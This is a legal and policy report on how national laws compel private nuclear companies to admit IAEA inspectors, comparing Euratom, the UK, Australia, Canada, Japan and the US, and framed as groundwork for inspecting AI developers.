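# National Laws That Make Private Nuclear Operators Admit International Inspectors, and What Such a Law Would Require of AI Developers

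## Why do nuclear inspections on private sites need a national law?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation, inspects civil nuclear activity to check that states do not divert it to weapons. Its inspectors visit reactors, fuel plants, laboratories and factories, some of which belong to private companies. Their right to enter comes from agreements between the IAEA and governments, which bind the states that sign them but not the companies that own the sites. If a company refuses entry, the government needs a rule of national law to compel it, and the treaty alone seldom provides one. National law that turns a state's treaty promises into duties on people and companies is called implementing legislation. International inspection of the companies that train the most capable AI models would face the same gap between what states have promised and what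 companies are legally required to do.

### What inspectors do on a site

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom and France. Every other member must accept IAEA safeguards, which are the accounting, monitoring and inspections the IAEA uses to check declared nuclear material and activities. A safeguards agreement between the state and the IAEA sets out what inspectors may examine. The IAEA's *Safeguards legal framework* lists three types: comprehensive agreements for NPT members without nuclear weapons, voluntary offer agreements for the five nuclear-weapon states, and item-specific agreements for states outside the treaty.

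Much of the work is accounting for nuclear material. *Handbook on Nuclear Law* (Stoiber, Cherf and colleagues, 2010), the IAEA's guide for countries drafting nuclear statutes, lists a plant operator's duties: measure its nuclear material, keep records, take physical inventories, and report losses above a fixed limit to the national authority. The state reports to the IAEA, which sends inspectors. Routine inspections check the state's declarations, while special inspections are for cases in which the IAEA finds the state's information inadequate, according to a tutorial on safeguards by NTI, a US non-profit group. Inspectors also compare the building with the design the state submitted, attach seals, install surveillance equipment and wipe surfaces for traces of undeclared work. The IAEA reported having around 275 inspectors, who made more than 3,000 field visits of all kinds in 2018.

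Until the 1990s, inspectors under this system went almost entirely to places that states had chosen to declare. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had built undeclared nuclear installations at its Tuwaitha research centre, which the IAEA had missed even though it was inspecting a reactor very close by. *The IAEA Additional Protocol* (Hirsch 2004) points out that the IAEA already had the power to investigate suspicious sites through special inspections, but had hardly ever used it.

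The IAEA's Board of Governors responded in 1997 by approving a model for a further agreement, the Additional Protocol. A state that adopts it declares much more, including buildings near its reactors, uranium mines, research on the nuclear fuel cycle and the manufacture of certain equipment. It also admits inspectors to more places, for visits called complementary access. Hirsch describes the protocol as an effort to turn inspectors "from accountants to detectives", but says it does not let them go wherever and whenever they like. At the end of 2024, 137 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol in force, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Another 47 had only the agreement, and four had neither.

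Visits follow fairly strict rules. *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004), from the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, explains each article of the US version, which repeats the model text. The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' written notice, with its reasons, but two hours can be enough when inspectors are already on the site for other work. Visits take place in working hours unless the state agrees otherwise, and government representatives may accompany the inspectors. If the visit concerns an inconsistency in the state's declaration, the IAEA ordinarily has to let the state explain first. The state can also ask for managed access, in which agreed limits, such as covering equipment or switching off computers, protect secrets while still letting inspectors answer their question.

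### The company is not a party

Safeguards agreements apply to nuclear material, and companies that handle it normally hold a licence and are used to government inspectors. The Additional Protocol made the problem of private owners larger because it also covers firms that have no nuclear material, such as manufacturers of rotor tubes for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Hirsch expected that states with many private manufacturers would have to pass legislation and issue regulations just to collect the information they had promised to declare. *Commerce Department Role in Implementing the U.S. Additional Protocol* (Lichtenbaum, 2004) estimated that up to 500 commercial locations or activities outside the U.S. nuclear regulator's jurisdiction would have to report, and that abandoned uranium mines might add more than 1,000 one-time declarations.

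Suppose the IAEA notices a mismatch between what a state has declared about a rotor-tube factory and what another country has reported importing from it. The state's explanation does not satisfy the IAEA, which announces a visit for the next day. The owner refuses to admit the inspectors. The IAEA has no police and no contract with the owner, so it can act only against the state, which its Board of Governors may report for non-compliance with a safeguards agreement (Department of Energy, 2021). The government therefore answers for the owner's refusal. But in a country with enforceable property rights, its officials need legal authority to enter the factory, and the state's agreement with the IAEA may not provide it.

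The protocol allows for this in some cases. The state must provide access to nuclear sites and uranium mines. For equipment makers and privately funded research, it must provide access or, if it cannot, make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the IAEA by other means. A government that fails to get inspectors into the rotor-tube factory is therefore not automatically in breach. But relying on that clause would be a poor plan. The IAEA wanted to see such factories because a secret enrichment programme would get its parts there, and documents handed over by the government are a weak substitute for an inspection.

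### When a treaty has direct effect

A country's constitution determines whether the treaty itself can bind the factory's owner. Stoiber and colleagues describe two main approaches. Under "transformation", the legislature or a regulator writes national rules that carry out the treaty, and only those rules bind companies. Courts may consult the treaty to interpret the rules but cannot apply it directly. Under "incorporation", the treaty becomes part of national law, either automatically through the constitution or through a short act passed for that treaty. Officials and courts can then apply its provisions directly, which lawyers call direct effect.

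Whether a treaty needs a statute to bind citizens depends largely on whether the legislature has to approve the treaty. Where the executive can conclude treaties on its own, giving them direct effect would let ministers impose duties on citizens without parliament's approval, so these countries tend to require a statute. This concern is much weaker where the legislature must approve a treaty before the state ratifies it.

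Even states that incorporate treaties into national law may need a further law, because many of them apply a treaty provision directly only if it is "self-executing", meaning that courts can enforce it without one. Countries differ on which provisions qualify, and sometimes the same country has treaties of both kinds. The US State Department said that an agreement with Hong Kong, which it sent to the Senate for approval before the territory's return to China in 1997, was self-executing and needed no legislation. But when President Bush sent the Additional Protocol to the Senate, his message referred to legislation "necessary to implement" it (Bush 2002, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*).

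A national law is needed because the protocol places its obligations on the state, which "shall provide" access or information. No article requires an owner to admit inspectors, names an officer who may enter without the owner's agreement, or sets a fine. A judge willing to apply the protocol directly might conclude that an owner ought to cooperate, but would have no penalty to impose on one who refused. Criminal penalties are the hardest to derive from a treaty, because courts generally expect a legislature to have already defined the offence and the punishment.

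### What the statute has to supply

Implementing legislation therefore has to require the owner to admit inspectors, give someone the power to enter if the owner refuses, set a penalty for refusal, and protect the company from harm that an inspection might cause. The IAEA's model provisions, which states are free to adapt, meet some of these requirements better than others.

The text that Stoiber and colleagues propose is strongest on the duty to admit inspectors. Any person whose activities fall under the safeguards agreement or its protocols "shall allow" the national authority and designated IAEA inspectors to carry out whatever measures either body considers necessary or appropriate for compliance. "Any person" covers the rotor-tube maker as well as the licensed power company. Because the duty refers to the agreement instead of repeating its terms, one short article covers every kind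 of visit that the state has promised. But the obligation is very broad. The test gives little help to an owner who thinks an inspector has asked for too much, because it depends on what the inspector's own organisation considers appropriate.

The model text gives little guidance on how inspectors can enter a site when the operator refuses. It gives national inspectors checking radiation safety and security access "at any time to all parts of the premises", and IAEA inspectors the access provided for in the safeguards agreement. But its articles on inspection and safeguards include no warrant procedure and no provision for calling the police, so each state has to add a procedure that fits its own constitution. For the United States, Lichtenbaum told the Senate that a visit would require the company's consent or an administrative search warrant (a court order allowing a regulatory inspection),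 unless the constitution required neither. The power to enter also has to belong to a national official. A 2008 presidential order authorises the US Secretary of Commerce, not the IAEA, to obtain and execute warrants for the sites that the Commerce Department regulates.

Penalties in the model law rise from a written warning through suspension or loss of a licence to fines and, for intentional violations with a criminal motive, prison. The drafters left the size of fines and the length of sentences blank, but they note that losing a licence can hurt more than a fine because it stops the business. That threat works on a reactor operator but not on a component maker that needs no nuclear licence, so deterring such a firm depends on the size of the fine and the chance of prosecution. An owner may appeal a regulator's decision, but the decision stays in force during the appeal. With a visit due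 in 24 hours, an automatic suspension would let any owner block the inspection by filing an appeal.

The company's own protection is the weakest part of the model. Inspectors may see layouts and manufacturing methods that competitors would pay for. A safeguards document reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) bars the IAEA from disclosing what it learns, with three exceptions: it may share necessary information with its own Board and staff, publish summary lists of safeguarded items, and publish more if all the states directly concerned agree. The company's consent is not required. The IAEA and its staff also have legal immunities, which the IAEA can waive but an injured company cannot. A company needs national law to give it a right it can use itself, for instance if its own government releases its declaration to the public. The handbook's model articles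 on safeguards contain no such clause.

### The United States volunteered

The NPT does not oblige nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, but the United States accepted them to persuade other countries to join the treaty. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open US civil nuclear sites to the same inspections that the treaty would impose on states without nuclear weapons, so that those states' industries would not be at a commercial disadvantage. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee called the offer critical to the treaty's acceptance by countries such as Germany and Japan. The resulting safeguards agreement dates from 1977 and came into force in 1980.

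A similar bargain led to the US Additional Protocol. Belgium, Canada, Germany, Japan and Spain resisted a strong model text in the 1990s because it would not apply to the United States. According to Hirsch, President Bill Clinton broke the deadlock by promising to apply the new measures at home as fully as US obligations under the NPT allowed. The IAEA explains that states with voluntary offers may choose which measures to accept. The United States accepted the entire model but added a right to exclude activities "with direct national security significance", and it alone decides when to use that right.

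Inspections on these terms are of little use for catching anyone. The IAEA already knows that the United States has nuclear weapons and undeclared nuclear activities, and the Senate committee saw little for the agency to discover there. The US government told the IAEA that it expected the visits mainly to improve inspections elsewhere. In its findings in the U.S. Code, under *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty—United States Additional Protocol Implementation*, Congress calls the protocol "completely voluntary" and gives encouragement to other countries as a reason for accepting it. The protocol was voluntary only for the government, because once it and the statute were in force, a company with a declared site had duties that it had never offered to take on.

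The United States took more than ten years to bring the protocol into force. It signed on 12 June 1998, and the Senate consented in March 2004. The implementing statute followed on 18 December 2006, and the protocol entered into force on 6 January 2009 (IAEA, *US Additional Protocol Enters into Force*). Part of the delay was deliberate. Under Article 17, the protocol could take effect only after the United States had notified the IAEA that it had met its own statutory and constitutional requirements. Lichtenbaum had told senators that the government would also wait for final industry regulations and for security assessments of sensitive sites. Had the protocol been binding from the day of signature, the government would have owed the IAEA access to private factories for eight and a half years before Congress passed the statute meant to secure that access.

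## How do Europe, Japan and other countries put the duty on operators?

Countries that accept IAEA inspections use different laws to bind private companies to them. The 27 members of the European Union share a treaty that lets European officials inspect a nuclear company directly. The United Kingdom and Australia name IAEA inspectors in their statutes, and Canada requires anyone who holds a nuclear licence to cooperate. Japan admits IAEA inspectors together with its own officials. These differences matter most when an owner refuses entry, or when a company has no nuclear material and perhaps no nuclear licence, like the maker of centrifuge rotor tubes in the earlier example.

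### European law that binds companies directly

The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) has the same members as the European Union. Its treaty requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to check that nobody diverts nuclear material from its declared use. Much of the safeguards chapter in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) applies to companies rather than governments. Anyone who runs a plant that produces or uses nuclear material must declare the plant's basic technical characteristics to the Commission, keep operating records and show them to the Commission on request.

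Under Article 81, Commission inspectors who show their credentials have access "at all times" to the places, data and people they need to see in order to apply safeguards. The Commission has to consult a country only before an inspector's first assignment there. The country may send officials along if they do not delay the inspectors. If someone opposes the inspection, the Commission must ask the President of the Court of Justice of the European Union for an order, and the President has three days to decide. When delay would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the President's approval afterwards. The Commission has no police, so in both cases the national authorities must then make sure that the inspectors get in.

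The Euratom procedure names the court, sets its deadline and makes the national authorities responsible for access, all of which the IAEA's model law leaves open. A judge reviews every forced inspection, but in urgent cases the review may come after the inspectors have entered. The court's three-day deadline would be slow for a visit under the Additional Protocol, which can come at 24 hours' notice, so the urgent procedure is probably more useful against an owner who has something to hide.

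Article 83 lists four sanctions in order of severity. The Commission can issue a warning, withdraw financial or technical assistance, place the company under outside administration for up to four months, or take away some or all of its nuclear material. Fines are not on the list, but losing its uranium would be far worse for a fuel manufacturer or power station than most fines because it would stop production. The Commission imposes these sanctions without a national prosecutor, but member states must ensure that companies comply.

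The treaty leaves the details of record-keeping to a regulation, which the Commission makes with the approval of the Council, where national ministers sit. The current one is the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025), which replaced Regulation 302/2005 and has applied since 6 July 2025. According to a European Commission notice (2025), a 2022 evaluation concluded that the old rules were becoming less effective, mostly because of new technology and changes in the nuclear sector.

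The regulation applies directly to companies in every member state, without a vote in any national parliament. The operator of a new plant must complete its technical declaration at least 200 days before the first nuclear material arrives. Operators normally report changes in their stock every month and take a physical inventory every calendar year. If a company outside the Community controls the plant, the local managers must carry out these duties, so they cannot cite instructions from a head office abroad as an excuse.

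These rules do not cover the rotor-tube maker, because the regulation applies only to companies that set up or run installations for nuclear material. None of its 44 articles gives IAEA inspectors a right of entry, although the Commission may pass the data it collects to the IAEA. The treaty makes the Commission responsible for compliance with Euratom's safeguards commitments to international organisations, so the Commission has grounds to use its own powers if a nuclear plant turns IAEA inspectors away. A factory without nuclear material, however, is a matter for national law.

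Ireland has no nuclear power stations, but it passed such a law, the *Containment of Nuclear Weapons Act 2003*. An authorised officer may enter, at any reasonable time, a place about which the Act requires someone to supply information, but may use force only with a warrant. So although Euratom has some of the strongest direct powers over nuclear companies, a member country still needs its own statute for the sites that the Additional Protocol added.

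### The Lingen case

In 1990 the Commission placed Advanced Nuclear Fuels GmbH, which ran a fuel fabrication plant at Lingen in north-western Germany, under administration. The company had accidentally sent enriched uranium to the United States, but it had not refused an inspection.

On 8 May 1990, workers at the Lingen plant left a loading pallet outside, near the store for empty containers, and forgot about it. The two containers on it still held three boxes of low-enriched uranium, weighing about 147 kilograms. Three days later, another employee was preparing a shipment of 72 empty containers for the company's American parent. The employee assumed that the forgotten containers were empty too and replaced their radioactive material labels with "empty" labels. The containers went by lorry to Luxembourg, by air to Seattle and by road to the parent company's plant at Richland, where a routine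 radiation check found the uranium on 15 May. The seals showed that nobody had removed any of it. The Lingen plant, which had not noticed that anything was missing, told the Commission on 16 May.

In the decision that followed, *90/413/Euratom* (1990), the European Commission accepted that nobody had meant to divert the material. The plant's accounts were otherwise nearly exact, with a discrepancy of about 0.1 per cent of its total stock. But the company had exported uranium without the required notice, and its records had been wrong. The Commission blamed a series of negligent acts, which were possible mainly because the plant had no back-up checks.

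The European Commission (1990) ruled out a warning as too mild and put the plant under administration for four months, from 21 August to 21 December, for safeguards matters only. The administrators had access to every document and office, and could give any instruction to managers and staff and bring in outside help. Their task was to check the plant's internal safeguards rules, change them if necessary and supervise how staff applied them. The treaty requires the member state to agree to the choice of administrators, and the Commission appointed them after the German government consented by letter.

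Advanced Nuclear Fuels appealed on 6 October. Under Article 83 an appeal suspends the sanction unless the Court orders otherwise, so the administrators lost their legal authority over the company after about six weeks. The Commission did not ask for immediate enforcement until 7 November. The company said it did not oppose the administration continuing. The Court granted the request on 7 December, two weeks before the term ended, in the European Court of Justice's *Advanced Nuclear Fuels GmbH v Commission of the European Communities* (1990).

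A hostile company could have used those two months to shut the administrators out. The IAEA's model law avoids this by keeping a regulator's decision in force during an appeal. The Euratom treaty's rule that an appeal suspends a decision covers only sanctions, however, so an owner could not stop a visit merely by appealing against an order to admit inspectors.

The Court dismissed the company's main arguments on 21 January 1993, according to a summary in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 52* (1993). The company argued that an unintended export was not a serious violation. The Court answered that any failure to meet the regulation's requirements was a violation, and that this one had prevented the Commission from knowing how much material the plant held. The company also pointed out that the breach had ended and it had changed its procedures before the Commission imposed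 the sanction. The Court found nothing in Article 83 that limited sanctions to continuing breaches.

Finally, the company argued that the sanction was disproportionate. It said the Commission could have sent inspectors instead, and that the administrators had made only recommendations because the company cooperated. The Court replied that inspectors could check the accounts, but administrators could impose changes against the management's will. It was also unclear whether the Commission would have been satisfied with the improvements the company made on its own initiative.

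The case shows that European law can put outsiders in charge of part of a private company without a national statute or prosecution. It is weaker evidence of how the system would handle a refusal, because the company reported its own mistake and cooperated throughout. Such a heavy penalty may also make other companies less willing to report their mistakes.

### Britain gives IAEA inspectors their own right of entry

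The United Kingdom gave IAEA inspectors a right of entry in its national law while it was still a member of Euratom. Under the *Nuclear Safeguards and Electricity (Finance) Act 1978*, they may enter any facility covered by the UK's safeguards agreement and do whatever their inspection reasonably requires. The *Nuclear Safeguards Act 2000* extends this right to the locations that the Additional Protocol opens to them. Both Acts give the right to the inspector personally. The 2000 Act allows a British official to accompany the inspector, but the right does not depend on the official's presence.

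No judge has to approve the visit. If the rotor-tube maker locks its gate, the inspector or an accompanying official can ask a police officer for help, and the officer may use whatever reasonable force the officer considers necessary. The Act's search warrants are for investigating crimes. A magistrate can issue one to British officers when there are reasonable grounds to suspect that premises contain evidence of an offence under the Act. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so the drafters had more freedom than American drafters, who had to work within constitutional limits on searches.

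Inspectors must still keep to the terms of the protocol and the safeguards agreement, including any managed access the two sides have arranged. The protocol lists the methods inspectors may use and adds "other objective measures", which leaves room for newer techniques. In Britain that phrase covers only measures a minister has specified in an order, so IAEA inspectors cannot use a new technique under that phrase on a British company's premises until a minister has listed it.

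It is an offence to wilfully obstruct an inspector, refuse a reasonable request without a reasonable excuse, or interfere with anything that inspectors have placed on the site. The penalty is a fine, and the Act sets no upper limit if the case goes to a higher court. Only giving false information or unlawfully disclosing information about a business can lead to prison, for up to two years. If a company commits an offence, its directors and managers are also guilty if they agreed to it or their neglect led to it. A rich company might be willing to pay the fine, but it would gain little by refusing, since the police could bring the inspectors in anyway.

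The government cannot inspect a company that has no nuclear licence unless it knows the company exists. The *Nuclear Safeguards Act 2000* allows ministers to make regulations that require companies of a particular kind to identify themselves to the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the UK's nuclear regulator. The regulator can then demand the information that the UK needs for its declarations to the IAEA, and a company that refuses without a reasonable excuse commits an offence. The Act originally also let a magistrate issue a warrant against a person who withheld such information, but that section is no longer in force. The government expected to use these powers rarely. According to the Act's official notes, it assumed that companies would provide information and access voluntarily, and it created the offences so that the UK could meet its obligations if one did not.

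Britain's departure from Euratom showed an advantage of this approach. The country had relied on Euratom for most of its safeguards law and needed a replacement. The *Nuclear Safeguards Act 2018* gave ministers the power to make regulations on records, reporting, inspection and monitoring. The Office for Nuclear Regulation must ensure that companies comply with them, according to the Act's official overview. The UK also signed new agreements with the IAEA in June 2018 to replace those that depended on its Euratom membership.

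But the Acts of 1978 and 2000 already gave IAEA inspectors a right of entry. To preserve it, Parliament only had to update the Acts' references to the old agreements. The Commission's inspectors got their authority from the Euratom treaty, so they had no such right in British law once the treaty stopped applying.

### Australia combines inspectors' powers with permits

Like the British model, Australia's Nuclear Non-Proliferation (Safeguards) Act 1987 names IAEA inspectors as well as the government's own. It also provides for search warrants and makes it an offence to obstruct an inspector.

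Australia's law differs from the British Act mainly in how it covers companies without nuclear material. Australia requires a permit to possess nuclear material or what its Act calls "associated items", which include certain equipment and technology. A manufacturer with no uranium may therefore need a permit for its equipment, and the government can enforce the permit's conditions. The British Act subjects such a company to inspection without making it apply for permission to do business. The Australian method burdens the company more, but the government learns who holds the equipment before any inspector asks.

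### Canada relies on the licence

Canada's Nuclear Safety and Control Act prohibits a range of nuclear activities without a licence from the national regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission. The Commission may issue a licence only if the applicant will make adequate provision for the measures needed to carry out Canada's international obligations. The General Nuclear Safety and Control Regulations require every licensee to take "all necessary measures" to help Canada comply with any applicable safeguards agreement. The Commission can add more specific conditions to an individual licence.

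An IAEA inspector can enter a Canadian reactor because the operator owes the regulator a duty to admit them. An operator that refused would breach a condition of its licence to run the plant. The regulator could then suspend or revoke the licence, and that threat is probably enough to make a power company comply. Breaching a licence condition is also an offence that can lead to a fine or prison. The regulator's own inspectors have separate statutory powers to enter.

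Licence conditions are simple to write, and the regulator can change them without going back to parliament. But a duty on "every licensee" does not bind a company that has no licence. To reach the rotor-tube maker, a country would have to require licences for more activities, as Australia did with its permits, or write a separate duty. Most countries do not require a licence to train an AI model, so a government that wanted to copy Canada's approach for AI developers would first have to create a licence.

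### Japan sends its own officials along

Japan's Act on the Regulation of Nuclear Source Material, Nuclear Fuel Material and Reactors, first passed in 1957, gives government officials the power to enter nuclear companies' offices and factories, examine records, question people and take samples. A separate provision lets people designated by the IAEA enter and carry out similar checks, within the limits of Japan's agreements with the IAEA. An official designated by the Nuclear Regulation Authority, the Japanese regulator, has to accompany them.

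A company that refuses or obstructs entry risks criminal punishment. Under the Act, the power of entry is not for criminal investigation, which separates these visits from police searches.

Japan changed the Act in 1999 to prepare for its Additional Protocol. Companies that do certain work without nuclear material, including making listed equipment, have to notify the government. IAEA inspectors can visit them too, again with a Japanese official. Japan's law therefore covers component makers that hold no nuclear licence, as Britain's does.

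### Who holds the right of entry

| Law | Who enters, and on whose authority | If the operator refuses | Penalty | Companies without a nuclear licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euratom treaty and regulation | Commission inspectors, under the treaty | Court order within three days, or an urgent Commission order; national authorities secure access | Warning, loss of assistance, administration for up to four months, or loss of nuclear material | Only if they run an installation for nuclear material |
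| UK Acts of 1978 and 2000 | IAEA inspectors, in their own right under statute | Under the 2000 Act, police may use reasonable force without a warrant | Fine; directors may also be liable | Yes, at locations within the Additional Protocol |
| Australian Act of 1987 | IAEA and Australian inspectors, under statute | Prosecution; the Act also provides for search warrants | Criminal penalties | Yes, if they hold items that need a permit |
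| Canadian Act and regulations | IAEA inspectors, through the licensee's duty to cooperate | The regulator acts against the licence or seeks prosecution | Loss of licence, fine or prison | Not through the duty on licensees |
| Japanese Act of 1957, as amended | IAEA inspectors, under statute but with a Japanese official | Prosecution | Criminal penalties | Yes, if they carry out activities they must notify |

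British and Australian statutes name the IAEA inspector, which gives a foreign inspector a right that he or she can use against the owner. Canada's licensing rules instead put a duty on the operator, which the Canadian regulator enforces. Euratom law gives the right to the European Commission's inspectors, so an IAEA inspector relying on that law alone could enter only alongside them.

Japan's law comes between these. It names the IAEA inspector, but in practice the inspector can use the right only when accompanying a Japanese official. This makes little difference when the government wants the visit to happen, and the owner may find it easier to deal with an official who speaks the language and knows the plant. But if the government has doubts about an inspection, the regulator could hold it up by not sending anyone, and the IAEA would have to complain to the government. In Britain, the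 inspector could still go to the site and ask to be let in, but would need police help to get past a locked gate.

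## How does an international nuclear inspector get into a private site in the United States?

An IAEA inspector has no right of their own to enter a private site in the United States. The US government has to approve each visit and send its own officials along, much as Japan does. If the owner objects, the government has to resolve the objection, and how it does so depends mainly on whether the company holds a nuclear licence. Power stations and fuel plants hold licences from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose rules require them to admit inspectors. Makers of centrifuge parts, some research laboratories and some uranium mines have no NRC licence. To cover these sites, Congress passed the United States Additional Protocol Implementation Act of 2006, which allows an owner to refuse consent and the government to ask a judge for a warrant.

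### Companies that hold a nuclear licence

Part 75 of the NRC's regulations, *Safeguards on Nuclear Material* (1980), carries out the US agreements with the IAEA. It applies to anyone with a licence from the NRC, or from one of the US states that license some nuclear materials in its place. It also covers companies that have applied to build a plant or receive nuclear material, and anyone who possesses material that the NRC regulates. It exempts sites that the government considers directly significant to national security.

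Under the safeguards agreement of 1980, the government keeps a list of plants eligible for IAEA inspection, and the NRC tells a company in writing when safeguards apply to its plant. The company must then let inspectors examine its accounting records, watch it measure nuclear material, take duplicate samples and install their own monitoring equipment. The United States and the IAEA negotiate a document for each plant that settles the details, such as where inspectors measure the material. The company can take part in the drafting, and the NRC then writes the necessary terms into the company's licence. If the company does not agree to the licence change, the NRC can impose it by order.

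Licensees must also accept complementary access under the Additional Protocol, and must tell the NRC within 30 days of beginning an activity the protocol covers. For every type of visit, the NRC confirms in writing the inspectors' identities and the dates they may come. If someone arrives with IAEA credentials that the NRC has not confirmed, the licensee must keep that person out and telephone the NRC within an hour. An NRC employee stays with the inspectors throughout the visit.

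If a company breaks these rules, the NRC can seek a court order or a civil penalty, and it can suspend or revoke a licence it issued. Wilful breach of most duties in Part 75 is also a crime under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The provisions that implement the Additional Protocol are an exception, so a licensee that blocked complementary access would face criminal penalties under the 2006 Act instead.

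The 2006 Act requires the government to seek the owner's consent before complementary access at any location, with no exception for licensed sites. Under Part 75, however, licensees "shall allow" such access once the NRC has approved it. Read literally, the Act would let a power company decline and wait for a warrant, and a statute prevails over a regulation when the two conflict. But a company whose business depends on its NRC licence has little reason to rely on that reading. None of this affects routine inspections under the 1980 agreement, because the Act covers only complementary access.

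### Who runs a visit to an unlicensed company

The Act let the president choose which agencies would write and enforce the detailed rules. President Bush did so in Executive Order 13458 of 4 February 2008. The order instructs the departments of State, Defense, Commerce and Energy, the Attorney General and the NRC each to issue any necessary regulations or procedures. The State Department also sends Congress the notifications the Act requires.

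This order expressly gives only the Commerce Department the power to obtain and execute warrants. If a licensed plant refused complementary access, the NRC or another agency would have to rely on a more general clause, which lets agencies carry out functions not assigned to any other agency. The order creates no rights that a company can enforce in court, so an owner who objects to a visit has to rely on the Act, the regulations or the Constitution.

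The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also enforces US export controls, handles this work. Its rules on visits, *Complementary Access* (2008) in the eCFR, make BIS the official host of the IAEA team and require BIS officials to stay with the team throughout the visit. The rules cover companies that must send BIS reports for the US declaration to the IAEA, such as manufacturers of listed equipment. They also cover a place missing from the declaration if the IAEA asks to see it and the US government agrees.

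The IAEA can visit uranium mines selectively to check for undeclared nuclear material or activities. It can visit the other locations that BIS handles only if there is a question about whether the US declaration is correct and complete, or an inconsistency in it. So a factory whose reports raise no questions should not normally receive inspectors.

### Notice and consent

The Act's first provision on access, section 8121 of *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* of the U.S. Code, forbids complementary access in the United States without the government's authorisation. The IAEA therefore cannot arrange such a visit directly with a company, even a willing one. The same section keeps the number of accompanying US officials to a minimum and excludes staff of the federal environmental, mine safety and workplace safety agencies from visits to private sites.

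Under section 8122 the government must give written notice to the owner, operator, occupant or person in charge, as soon as possible after the IAEA asks for access. If officials cannot deliver the notice, they may post it prominently at the site. Each visit needs a new notice, which has to state:

- the purpose of the visit
- the basis on which the site was selected
- what the inspectors will do there
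- when the visit will start and how long it should last
- the inspectors' names and titles.

The owner therefore learns why the inspectors are coming before deciding whether to let them in. The IAEA team and the US officials must show their credentials before they enter and must follow the site's safety and security rules. Most financial, personnel and research data are off limits unless the protocol requires access to them.

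Section 8123 then requires a US official to "seek or have" the consent of the owner, operator, occupant or person in charge, who may withhold it "for any reason or no reason". BIS asks for an answer within four hours of the notice. If the company refuses or does not reply in time, BIS will apply for a warrant.

A company that agrees to a visit must open any area, item or record the inspectors need for the visit, except activities of direct national security significance and export-controlled military technology. BIS can send an advance team at no charge to help the company prepare, but may have trouble doing so at 24 hours' notice. A company can also ask the government to negotiate a standing arrangement with the IAEA for managed access at its site, and may observe the negotiations. With such an arrangement in place, the company can still refuse a particular visit.

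### What the government must tell a judge

If the owner does not consent, the government can apply to a federal district judge or magistrate judge for an administrative search warrant. Unless the government requests otherwise, the proceedings are *ex parte*, meaning the judge hears only the government's side before deciding whether to issue the warrant.

The government supports its application with an affidavit, a sworn written statement. According to the U.S. Code, the affidavit must contain eight things:

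- a statement that the Additional Protocol is in force
- a statement that the site is subject to complementary access under it
- a statement that the visit has a purpose consistent with Article 4 of the protocol, which lists the permitted purposes
- a statement that the request itself complies with Article 4, which also contains the rules on notice
- an assurance that the IAEA will do and collect only what Article 6 allows
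- a list of the items, documents and areas to be searched and seized
- the earliest starting time, the expected length of the visit and the times of day
- the ground on which the site was selected.

The Act allows a site to be selected on two grounds. The first is probable cause, based on specific evidence, to believe that information the regulations require about a location is wrong or incomplete, and that the site contains evidence of this. The second is a "reasonable general administrative plan based upon specific neutral criteria". Under such a plan, officials might choose sites at random, or take all mines above a certain size in turn, so that they cannot single out a company they dislike. Both grounds come from Supreme Court decisions on regulatory inspections.

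A judge who receives a complete affidavit "shall promptly issue" the warrant. The Act does not call for the judge to consider whether the visit is worthwhile or serves American interests. Several of the statements required in the affidavit are close to formalities, since they concern the treaty rather than the company. If a judge refused a warrant, the most likely reason would be that the government had not shown a proper ground for selecting the site.

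The neutral plan suits visits to mines, which the IAEA may make selectively, but it is harder to use for factories. As the Senate Foreign Relations Committee explained, the protocol forbids the IAEA to verify declarations "mechanistically or systematically", and access to an equipment maker has to concern a question or an inconsistency. An inconsistency will often come with specific evidence, such as another country's import figures, that could establish probable cause. But the IAEA might have a reasonable question about a declaration without any evidence that it is false. The government would then have to convince the judge that an unanswered IAEA question can itself be a neutral criterion, and the Act does not make clear whether it can.

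The warrant repeats the contents of the affidavit and also identifies the IAEA team and the US officials accompanying it, so the government might have to return to the judge if an inspector is replaced late. The list of areas and documents matters more to the company, because the terms of the warrant limit the visit. An owner who consents agrees to open whatever the inspectors need for their purpose, so a cautious owner with nothing to hide might insist on a warrant just to get a written list.

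### Entry at two hours' notice

The Act allows the government to enter without consent or a warrant in one situation, when the Additional Protocol requires access at two hours' notice or less. This happens only when inspectors are already visiting a nuclear site and want to see another place on it. Waiting for a warrant would give the operator time to clear that place out before they saw it.

Under this exception, the government may enter only "to the extent such access is consistent with the Fourth Amendment", which prohibits unreasonable searches. Congress let officials search without a warrant wherever the Constitution already allows it, rather than specifying the sites. Their power to do so is probably greatest at a licensed reactor, because courts permit some inspections of closely regulated industries without a warrant.

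This makes it risky for an operator to refuse. Refusal is lawful if the Constitution does not allow the entry but may be an offence if it does, and a court might not decide which until long after the inspectors have left. An unlicensed equipment maker with its own factory does not face this problem, because the IAEA must give at least 24 hours' notice of a visit there.

### When refusing becomes an offence

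Section 8124 makes it unlawful for anyone to wilfully refuse, disrupt, delay or otherwise impede complementary access. This seems at first to contradict section 8123, which lets an owner refuse without a reason.

Section 8124 protects only access "authorized by this subchapter". When an owner withholds consent, the subchapter does not yet authorise anyone to enter, unless the exception for short notice applies. The owner has broken no law by refusing, but the government must now get a warrant. Once a judge issues the warrant, the visit is authorised without the owner's consent, and wilfully locking the gate is then an offence. The Act does not spell out this sequence, but any other reading would punish people for using a right that the previous section gives them.

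An owner who consents to a visit and then obstructs the inspectors can also commit the offence, since consent authorises the visit too. The Act has no rule for an owner who openly withdraws consent partway through. The government's safest course would be to stop the visit and get a warrant.

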